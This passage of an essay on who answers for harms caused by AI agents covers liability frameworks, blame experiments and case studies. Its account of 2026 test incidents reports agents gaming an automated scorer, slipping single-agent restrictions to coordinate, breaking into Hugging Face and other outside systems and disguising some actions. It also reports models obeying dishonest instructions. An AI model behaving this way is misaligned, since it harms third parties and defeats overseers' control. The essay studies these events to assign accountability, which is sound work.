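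The presumption would fail if the developer had only $3 million. It might even encourage large companies to put their coordinating agents into small subsidiaries, so it would work better with compulsory insurance or parent-company liability.

### Dividing fault between user and developer

Yao's framework deals with a different division, between the person who gives an agent a task and the company that built the agent. He classifies the particular step that caused the harm, because one incident may involve several kinds of interaction.

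If the user controls each step, the AI is a *tool*, and ordinary rules on defects and warnings apply. In *collaboration*, either the person or the AI may set the direction. When the person sets the goal and the agent chooses how to reach it, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, so the user is generally not liable for methods they neither controlled nor approved. A professional who follows the AI's advice has a duty to check it, but liability may shift to the developer if the system hid how uncertain the advice was. In *autonomous drift*, the agent pursues a goal that nobody gave it. Yao compares this to an employee's frolic and holds that the user is not liable and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

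To categorize a step, a court would check the log for a human goal, a chain of subgoals connecting that goal to the harmful step, permission for the step, and the user's confirmation if the step was high-risk. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The sponsorship was meant to get him into the event, so this was collaboration rather than drift. He had never approved such a payment, and the developer may be liable for letting an agent make one without asking.

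The comparison with employees and contractors explains why the user may escape liability, but it doesn't explain why the developer should pay. When an employee causes harm while pursuing their own purposes instead of doing their job, the employee is liable. An AI agent has no money and is not a legal person, so Yao has to rely on product liability to hold the developer responsible. Whether the developer should be strictly liable then depends on the merits of strict liability rather than on the comparison.

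Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers. An agent should get confirmation before any high-risk action, show how certain its advice is, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep tamper-evident logs. If the logs were missing, a court could draw an adverse inference against whoever controlled the logging, so firms could not avoid liability simply by keeping no logs.

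The first requirement needs limits. Yao counts actions that affect third parties as high-risk, and every hospital booking affects a patient. If the clerk had to confirm nine hundred bookings a day, she would soon press the button by reflex. Asking her only about letters in which the text and the priority box disagree would be more useful. The framework is also little help in choosing among several developers, so it complements Srinivasan's proposals but cannot replace them.

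A Harvard group has suggested classifying AI agents much as medieval English law distinguished dogs, foxes and wolves. According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), the aim is to hold whoever actually controls an agent liable.

### Should developers pay without fault?

The remaining dispute is whether AI developers should be strictly liable for what their agents do or liable only when they are careless. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Ryan Calo doubts that US courts will impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if the courts consider AI socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence while the standards for testing and monitoring agents are still unsettled. Calo thinks liability for negligence can still push companies to take more care, as it has in computer security.

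Anat Lior, also a law professor, thinks proving fault need not be so hard. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that without examining the software. This would work for the booking agent, since a reasonable scheduler does not put a letter marked "urgent" in the routine queue. It works less well when nobody can say what a reasonable agent would have done, such as when two patients with different but serious needs compete for the last early slot.

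A strong argument for strict liability is that negligence lets careful firms ignore the harm they still cause. Suppose a firm would earn $60,000 from running an agent. With the $40,000 precaution, there would still be a 0.4% chance of $10 million in harm, an expected loss of $40,000. The total cost is $80,000, so the agent is not worth running unless others benefit too. Under negligence, a careful firm pays only for the precaution and runs the agent for a profit of $20,000. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $20,000 and would not run the agent. Shavell makes the same point about activities in general.

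Strict liability also has drawbacks. A firm with limited assets may take more care under negligence, as the earlier calculation showed. Yao warns that unpredictable liability could discourage innovation or lead companies to move to places with weaker laws. A base model's developer may know little about the hospital that uses its model. If only the developer were liable, the hospital would have less reason to run the cheap test on its own letters. Lior thinks frontier labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host or deploy a model may deserve a share when their choices contributed to the harm.

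US lawmakers had not settled who is liable when AI agents cause harm by December 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House preferred lawsuits to new safety rules, though experts doubted that existing law covers rogue agents. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push to hold both makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that gaps remain, especially for model developers.

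A compromise would make the developer or coordinating firm strictly liable to the victim and let it recover from anyone whose negligence contributed to the harm. The patient could sue one solvent company, and a hospital that had skipped an easy test would still expect to pay part of the damages. To avoid recreating the problem of the three firms, courts would have to divide the damages according to who could have prevented the harm most cheaply, rather than equally.

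## Where blame fell in actual cases and experiments

The hospital's booking clerk, who would probably take the blame for the delayed scan, is what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system can similarly protect the system and its makers, by absorbing the blame when it fails despite having had only limited control over it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, where much of the blame went to the plant's operators, and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009, where much of it went to the pilots.

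Such a person may well have made a mistake, but she is a crumple zone because her share of the blame is much larger than her share of the control. To recognise a crumple zone, we have to compare what each contributor could have done with what happened to them afterwards.

### Two cars and a chatbot

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was the safety driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while its software was driving, and had reduced the crew from two people to one some months earlier.

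The Board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of safety drivers, Herzberg's decision to cross there, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

Vasquez was the only one of these contributors to face criminal charges. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, more than five years after the crash, and received three years of probation. A prosecutor had decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber as a company. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death, for an undisclosed sum.

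Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part. She could have braked, and looking at a phone while driving is careless by any ordinary standard. But people are bad at watching a machine that rarely requires intervention, and the Board faulted Uber for doing too little about this. The managers who put only one person in the car had at least as much control over the risk as she did. On Thompson's view of shared responsibility, blaming them too would not have made her less blameworthy.

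The company fared worse in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, on. He dropped his phone, and as he reached down for it, the car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the parked vehicle.

A federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla in August 2025, more than six years after the crash. It valued the losses at about $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla, which blamed McGee alone, said it would appeal. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

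The jury therefore assigned most of the fault to the driver, even though Tesla received the larger bill. More than four-fifths of that bill is punishment for Tesla's own conduct and does not follow from its 33% share of the fault. A jury can evidently consider the nearest human the main culprit and still hold the manufacturer liable.

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. Air Canada refused the refund and argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". In its February 2024 decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the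 tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

The tribunal held Air Canada liable because the chatbot was part of its website and the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate. It did not need to know how the chatbot worked or who had built it. The airline also had no employee in the conversation to blame. A moral crumple zone requires a human near the harm, and companies are removing humans from many of the tasks they give to AI agents.

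### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. No human was steering them. Hilbert's example of a single cybersecurity agent that escaped its test seems to describe the same event, although hundreds of agents took part.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit a known software flaw. Each agent was supposed to work alone. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with the research group Redwood Research, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents got round this restriction and began exchanging messages. Between 8 and 13 July they sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

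Many of the agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed came from those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they expected the automated scorer to detect this and fail them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. But OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check they expected, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

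The agents' written reasoning shows that they often recognised the attack as outside their task. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. A few agents refused to take part. But of the 533 that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, METR found that more than 90% quickly joined.

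The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The company stopped the intrusion by itself, as KQED reported, and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests.

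Many people contributed. OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around restrictions, and its staff ran the test with weaker safeguards than the company uses for its public products. The makers of ExploitGym had included impossible tasks by accident, an outside supplier's software had unknown flaws, and somebody had left working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Hugging Face's servers also had flaws. But the outsiders could not have known that OpenAI's agents were about to exploit their mistakes, whereas OpenAI had several warnings.

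In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier version of the message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On-call staff traced a 27 June monitoring alert to agents exchanging messages, but decided that the test did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team repaired some of the flaws, which also wiped the message board, and the tests resumed. OpenAI says the leaders of that response did not know about the board or what the agents' communication meant.

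The company says it already ran monitors on many training runs to read agents' written reasoning, but had not used them on this test. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that giving the model the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could make it over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test.

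These findings come from OpenAI's own experiments after the event, and a monitor deployed in August may be better than the one OpenAI had in July. Still, the findings make it hard to argue that nobody could have affected the outcome.

### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after the attack. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments.

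The suit relies on consumer protection and public nuisance law. It accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs, monitoring its experiments badly and misleading the public about safety, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It also alleges that the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

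In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson responded that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. This is a weak excuse, because if every lab knew that its agents might misbehave in this way, OpenAI had more reason to expect it. The response is fairer as a complaint about selective enforcement.

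California wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it surrender any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is roughly the value of the computing credits that METR used in its six-day investigation. The court might count every misleading statement to every user instead, and the total could then be enormous.

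Neither the penalties nor the surrendered profits are designed to cover what the intrusion cost Hugging Face. The incident was also costing OpenAI millions by early August, according to Forlini (2026) in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*. But no settled rule requires a lab to compensate the companies its agents attack, as The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* points out.

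### Which gaps the break-in leaves open

Of the four responsibility gaps that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe, it is easiest to doubt that there is a culpability gap here, at least for OpenAI as a whole. Its staff had seen agents communicate and reach the internet before the attack, and the company could have stopped the test or monitored it more closely. The risk that agents in a hacking test may escape and attack someone else is specific enough to suggest precautions, even though nobody could have predicted which flaws the agents would find or that they would choose Hugging Face.

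It is harder to say whether any individual at OpenAI deserves blame. Someone who knew everything its teams knew by early July would have had good reason to stop the test, but that knowledge was divided among them, so this looks like a problem of many hands within one company. The on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June would be an obvious crumple zone, because they were closest to the warning. Whether they were careless depends on what they had been told about such alerts and whether they had authority to stop a test. If they had neither guidance nor authority, more of the blame belongs to whoever was in charge of the procedures.

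So far, blame has mostly fallen on the company and its chief executive. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) names OpenAI's chief executive in its title. The Iowa Attorney General, speaking as part of a coalition of states, blamed OpenAI for mismanaging a security test. Thompson objected to both responses, and neither response identifies who decided to run the test without the monitors.

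The moral accountability gap, an inability to explain what happened, is surprisingly small. METR's investigators received about 1,300 records of individual agents, including their reasoning, and could reconstruct why the agents joined the attack. Agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the records, but Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that every disguise the investigators saw was an easily noticed test. METR also had so much material that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. Even so, Hugging Face can learn far more about its intruders than most hacking victims can.

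Public accountability was much weaker. Strictly speaking, a public accountability gap concerns public bodies rather than companies like OpenAI, but the public has a similar interest in questioning OpenAI about a risk it imposed on others. OpenAI agreed to METR's investigation and shared a lot of data. It also set the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information, though METR says the report mentions every redaction important to its conclusions.

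The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so METR could explain what the agents did but not judge whether the company had taken enough care. METR also admits that some of its wording and redactions reflected a concern that companies might stop inviting outsiders in. The concern is understandable, but a reviewer that depends on invitations can't easily judge a company harshly. California can compel OpenAI to produce documents, and the state's investigators apparently learned of more than 50 incidents that were not public.

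The active responsibility gap was the most serious of the four. Before the attack, several groups each had part of the duty to notice and stop dangerous behaviour, but no one made sure that a warning to one group reached the others. The team that saw the messages in May did not lead the response in July. Unlike the hospital and its suppliers, these groups had a common superior, who could have put one person in charge of all such warnings.

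### A misconfigured test

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had also broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The Next Web reported on the first disclosures, which involved three companies. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

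Anthropic blamed the models' behavior as well as the misconfiguration. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done.

Aristotle counted ignorance of the circumstances as an excuse, and a human tester who had been told that a network was a replica could use it. The excuse would weaken as evidence accumulated that the network was real. On most views the models cannot be culpable, but comparing them with a human tester helps to separate two human failures. Someone at Anthropic or a contractor set up the test wrongly, and Anthropic had trained models that did not stop when they should have.

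These incidents resemble the case of the two factories that together kill the fish. A correct configuration would have kept the models away from real systems, and a more cautious model would have stopped even with internet access. Because either could have prevented the harm, neither failure excuses the other. Anthropic was responsible for the models and, at a minimum, for choosing and checking the test, so the fact that the causes included both a person's mistake and a model's conduct does not by itself move responsibility outside the company.

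OpenAI's agents had to defeat controls meant to contain them, whereas Anthropic's models already had an open internet connection. Anthropic therefore has a weaker claim that the escape was unforeseeable, since checking a test's internet connection is a simple precaution. But the conduct of OpenAI's agents is more worrying, because many of them recognised that they were attacking a real company and carried on, while Anthropic's models had been misinformed about where they were.

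California's AB 316 already bars "the AI did it" as a defence in civil cases, though The Next Web treats it as an open question whether this could ever be a defence.

### Whom people blame in experiments

Courts and prosecutors decide few cases about AI, so experiments can help show how ordinary people assign blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave participants in the UK and the US a story in which money disappears from hacked bank accounts. In the first study, with 50 participants, a user asks an AI to make money and the AI decides by itself to hack the accounts. On separate scales from 0 to 100, participants gave the AI an average of 78 for blame and the user 45.

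The second study divided about 160 people among three versions of the story. In one, the user tells the AI to make money by hacking accounts. Another repeats the first study. In the last, the AI itself decides to seek power and hacks the accounts to pay for it. The average ratings were as follows:

| Who chose what | User as cause | AI as cause | Blame for user | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
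| User chose the goal and the hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

Participants blamed the user much less when the AI chose the means, but letting it choose the goal as well hardly reduced the blame further. They still gave the user a blame rating of about 49 for a crime the user had neither requested nor suggested. They may have thought that anyone who uses such a system takes a risk.

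In the first version, the blame ratings add up to 134. Participants could blame both parties heavily, and they did, which counts against the idea that each harm has a fixed amount of blame to divide. But blame for one party can reduce blame for another. When Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story, participants saw the developer as an important cause and the user as less of one, though the AI's rating did not fall.

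When the human and the AI swapped roles, participants consistently saw the human as the greater cause, even when both did the same thing. In another study, Carro and Lagnado divided the AI into a language model and the agent built around it, and participants thought the agent contributed more. If people judge firms the same way, they may blame the application firm that built the hospital's booking agent more than the developer of its model, even if the developer could have prevented the delay more easily.

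These results do not contradict Elish, even though participants often blamed the machine more than the person. The user in these stories is at the start of the chain and the AI is closest to the harm, so the experiment does not test what happens to someone who was supposed to be supervising. Carro and Lagnado also told participants exactly what each party had done. After a real accident, people often disagree about this, and a company may have an interest in drawing attention to the operator.

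Other experiments have produced mixed results. Carro and Lagnado cite two studies of self-driving vehicles in which people blamed the human less than the system, and a farming study in which a robot received less blame than a human or a company that made the same decision. In another experiment, people who attributed a mind to an AI blamed it more and held the human less accountable. If that result generalizes, a company could benefit from presenting its product as a thinking colleague.

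Participants lose nothing by blaming an AI, and the AI can't compensate anyone. The ratings measure how people feel about a story, but a jury has to choose among defendants who can pay.

### Dishonesty by delegation

People may also behave differently if they can leave the dishonest part of a task to a machine. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main experiments, participants saw a die roll and had to report the result. They earned more money for reporting higher numbers, so they could gain by lying.

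About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Among participants who had to instruct a machine to report for them, about 75% were honest when they had to write an explicit rule for each number. When they only had to set a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, more than 84% cheated, which they could do without telling the machine to lie.

In further experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a language model or another person. They did not always ask models to cheat more often than they asked people, but the models were far more likely than people to obey fully dishonest instructions. Warning the models reduced their compliance, especially when the warning explicitly forbade that kind of cheating, but usually did not eliminate it. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well comply at different rates. The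 effect of vague goals on the human participants doesn't depend on how obedient a particular model is.

Taken with Carro and Lagnado's results, this suggests that users have an unwelcome incentive to set a goal and leave the means to the AI. They may find it easier to be dishonest and may also receive less blame, since the average blame for the user fell from 87 to 50 when the AI chose to hack the accounts. The comparison isn't exact, because the user in that story only wanted money, while many participants in the die game presumably knew what a machine set to maximise profit would do. Observers might be harsher if they knew this too. An investigator should therefore ask what the user expected the agent to do, as well as what the user told it to do.

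A company manager who tells an AI agent to "reduce waiting times" without ruling out falsified records may not have given a dishonest instruction. But if she expected the agent to falsify records, or should have, her vague wording does little to excuse her.

### Workers who have to explain the AI's decisions

Some workers have to answer for an AI's decisions every day, even when nothing goes wrong. Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee interviewed 16 such workers in the United States for a 2026 conference paper that SmarterArticles describes. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in management, and all had regularly used a decision-support AI system for at least three months. Each interview took place at work and lasted about an hour and a half.

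The researchers found three arrangements. In one, the AI is an *assistant*, and a professional such as a doctor makes the decision and answers for it. In another, the AI is a *manager* and, for instance, draws up a schedule that becomes the default. Workers may depart from the schedule, but one participant said that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending".

In the remaining arrangement, the AI is an *arbiter*. It decides, for example, whether to approve a loan, and the worker has to explain the result to the customer. "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer," one participant in finance said. Another complained that the system left the staff "in the dark". The researchers call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, because the worker must still answer for a decision she no longer makes.

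These workers wanted explanations they could pass on to customers, including what the customer could have done differently. They also wanted a way to report circumstances the system could not take into account, such as a bankruptcy that followed a medical emergency. Without these, the worker facing the customer can neither justify the decision nor change it. That is a moral accountability gap, although a company could point to the worker as proof that somebody is accountable.

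Sixteen interviews cannot show how common this is. The researchers chose contrasting cases rather than a representative sample, and it is hard to separate the effect of the AI's role from that of the industry. They did not interview the managers who bought the systems, the engineers who built them or the customers. But SmarterArticles cites a multi-year field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, by Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić, which likewise found workers defending AI decisions they had not made. When these workers could not keep learning from the people they dealt with, the duty to explain tended to become pressure to accept the AI's answer.

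The interviews complicate the popular advice to name a human accountable for every decision. That recommendation came out of a September 2026 survey in which MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked 29 experts whether governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail, and 72% agreed. Another recommendation was to govern the whole system, including the people who built it and the company that deployed it. SmarterArticles points out that a company can name someone much more easily than it can organise shared responsibility.

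As Kozlovski argued, naming someone as responsible is not enough unless that person has a practical way to act. If the hospital named the booking clerk, it would deliberately create a moral crumple zone, because she would take more of the blame without gaining any control.

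## Whether institutions can correct AI failures before they compound

Naming someone to answer for the hospital's booking agent does not make the next patient safer unless somebody also repairs the agent. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect companies, markets and regulators to bring about most such repairs, as they did with earlier technologies. They make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025.

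### The case for relying on institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They expect it to transform society, but over decades, and they think people can keep control of it without drastic new policies. They add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the word does not mean "mundane or predictable".

Their argument about accidents has four parts:

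1. Developers and deployers have the primary responsibility for preventing accidents.
2. Markets often give them enough reason to do so, because AI that nobody controls well makes too many errors to be good business.
3. Where a company can leave others to bear the cost of its poor safety, regulation should make the company bear it.
4. Some accidents will happen anyway, so society should prepare in advance to limit the damage. They call this resilience.

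The third part rests on history. Companies in industries from steamboats to meatpacking competed by cutting corners on safety, and Narayanan and Kapoor hold that such races end once regulation makes companies pay for the harm. They see a similar pattern in self-driving cars. Waymo, which was cautious, has the best safety record and leads the field. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

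A handful of companies is too few to show that safety caused success, but the explanation is plausible because fatal crashes are widely publicized. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite social media as an industry where the same pressures did not work. Critics blame its recommendation algorithms for many social ills, yet the companies have arguably neglected safety, and regulators have been slow to act. After a car crash, people can usually tell whether the product failed, and if it did, the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once, but researchers still disagree about what harm social media algorithms do. Transport has also had more than a century to develop safety standards, and in the car's early decades people did not think safety was the manufacturer's job.

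Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. The booking agent has features of both. A patient whose scan comes late may never suspect the agent, because hospitals had long waits before AI. But the mistake is obvious once someone compares her letter with her booking. Correcting the fault therefore depends on someone having a reason to compare them.

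### What the critics dispute

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the risks of AI arise mainly when organisations deploy it, rather than during development. They also expect organisations to require reliable performance on minor tasks before trusting a system with important ones. The break-in at Hugging Face challenges both claims, because OpenAI's agents did the damage during a test, before any customer could have rejected them. But the agents got in through exposed credentials and flawed servers, and Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by itself. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that much of the defence against misbehaving AI lies in ordinary security.

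Narayanan and Kapoor's faith in markets is also open to question. A lab that expects a huge reward for being first may accept errors that a cautious firm would not, and an agent that is almost always right can still do great harm with a single error. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a race for competitive advantage might be an exception to the usual pattern, and that a careless company's eventual bankruptcy is little comfort if the company is powerful enough to do catastrophic damage first. They propose regulating each sector to address the first problem, and they oppose such concentrations of power to address the second.

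theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will be able to do everything people can do, including managing other AIs. This seems too simple an account of correcting failures. A very capable AI could check every booking the hospital ever made, but somebody would still have to compensate the patient and somebody would need the authority to withdraw the agent. Greater ability matters more for timing, since a capable agent can do more damage before anyone intervenes.

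In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct unless a discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. Four months later, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) described institutions as an important source of stability that nevertheless "need serious reforms". They called resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. The 2025 essay had already put resilience at the centre of policy, so they have not reversed their position. But their optimism depends on reform, and an institution that fails today would not refute them if somebody reformed it in time.

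### Five steps to a correction

To correct a failure, institutions have to detect it, trace it to its causes, compensate the people it harmed, learn from it and change what caused it. They can take more of these steps than one might expect even when there is no one to blame.

| Step | At the hospital | Possible if no one is to blame? |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Someone notices urgent letters in the routine queue | Yes |
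| Trace | Investigators find that the agent reads only the priority box | Yes, if the records exist |
| Pay | The patient receives compensation | Not through a negligence claim, but possibly through strict liability or a compensation fund |
| Learn | Other hospitals hear about the fault | Yes |
| Change | The application firm rewrites the priority rules | Yes, if someone has the duty and the power |

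Detecting a failure mostly requires somebody to compare what a system did with what happened afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the hospital software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting a disease that doctors had already begun to treat. Finding this out did not require identifying a culprit, but it did require people who thought it was their job to look, and in an active responsibility gap nobody thinks so.

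A victim can detect an attack and still be unable to trace it. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), Hugging Face reported the attack to the FBI without knowing who or what was behind it. OpenAI, which had the agents' records, later identified the agents as its own. If a less forthcoming company had run the test, Hugging Face might still be looking for a human hacker.

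Investigators can also trace a failure to the wrong level. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to calling OpenAI's agents "rogue". They warn that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour and neglect the design of the test and the managers' decisions may end up supplying the company's defence. They seem right about where to look for people who could have acted differently. But investigators also have to understand why the agents joined the attack, or they won't know what to change in the next model.

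A responsibility gap most directly blocks compensation, because a negligence claim fails if everyone was careful. The problem of many hands can also block it if the patient cannot prove who contributed to the harm.

The last step can be taken without first deciding who is to blame. After the "flash crash" of May 2010, in which automated high-speed trading probably played a part, US regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too sharply. They did not need to determine which trader or program was at fault. But they had the authority to change the rules for the whole market, and no one has that authority over the hospital and all its suppliers.

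### Learning without blame

Civil aviation has gone furthest in separating learning from blame. Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, generally imposes no penalty for an accidental violation reported within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway because of confusing lights can therefore report the problem before it causes a crash.

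The on-call staff at OpenAI who let the test continue on 27 June were in a similar position. If they had expected to lose their jobs for misjudging an alert, they would have had a reason to say as little as possible about it. With protection like the pilot's, they could have explained why the alert looked harmless, and other labs could have checked their own alerts.

Thompson thought the 11 September commission had made its report less useful by avoiding individual blame. A scheme like NASA's also partly addresses this complaint, because its reports describe individual errors in detail and leave out only the names.

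However, the scheme protects individuals who admit mistakes, such as mechanics, and does not relieve companies of the cost of a crash. An airline that loses an aircraft still has to compensate the passengers' families and may lose its licence. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, regulators' power to penalise companies keeps aviation's safety standards in place as airlines and manufacturers adopt AI.

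If we copied only the lenient half, AI companies would have less reason to look for faults. A firm that bears none of the cost of late scans has little reason, apart from its reputation, to check whether its agent causes them. But if firms have to pay, a company that expects to be sued may avoid writing down what it finds. One possible compromise is to stop plaintiffs from using a voluntary report as an admission of fault, but still let them obtain the underlying logs. Reporting a fault then wouldn't hurt the company in court, though the company could still have to pay for the harm.

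### When harm doubles

How much a slow correction costs depends on whether the harm grows in the meantime. Suppose a fault causes ten harms a day, each costing $1,000. After 30 days, the total is

10 × $1,000 × 30 = $300,000,

and correcting the fault on day 15 saves half of that.

Now suppose that the daily number doubles every five days. More hospitals might be installing the agent, for example, or the agent might be storing its mistakes in memory and repeating them. If the growth is smooth, the total after *t* days is

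$10,000 × (5 ÷ 0.693) × (2^(*t*/5) − 1),

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.

| Day of correction | Ten harms a day throughout | Doubling every five days |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | $150,000 | $0.5 million |
| 18 | $180,000 | $0.8 million |
| 30 | $300,000 | $4.5 million |

About half of the $4.5 million comes from the last five days. Correcting the fault by day 15 now saves almost 90% of the total.

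If the developer discovers the fault on day 15 but changes nothing until it has to report it, the total would reach $0.8 million under the 72-hour deadline that New York will soon impose for the most serious incidents, and $4.5 million under California's usual 15-day deadline. Both laws allow the developer to repair the fault sooner, and filing a report does not repair it.

Other institutions take much longer:

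- **Disclosure.** An OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government health portal in June 2026, and OpenAI revealed this only in September, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).
- **Recalls.** The US road safety regulator opened an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, although the remedy was a software update that it could send over the air.
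- **Lawsuits.** Jake Moffatt waited about fifteen months for a decision on his Air Canada fare. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* reached its verdict more than six years after the crash.

A fault that doubled every five days for three months would end up causing 2.6 million harms a day. In practice, the growth would end sooner, either because something stopped it or because there were no victims left. A court or a recall would come too late to stop it. Within the first two weeks, usually only the developer and the deployer can act.

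Courts and regulators can still affect such a failure by making companies expect to pay for the harm. Finding the fault on day 15 instead of day 30 then saves the developer about $4 million, which would pay for a good deal of monitoring.

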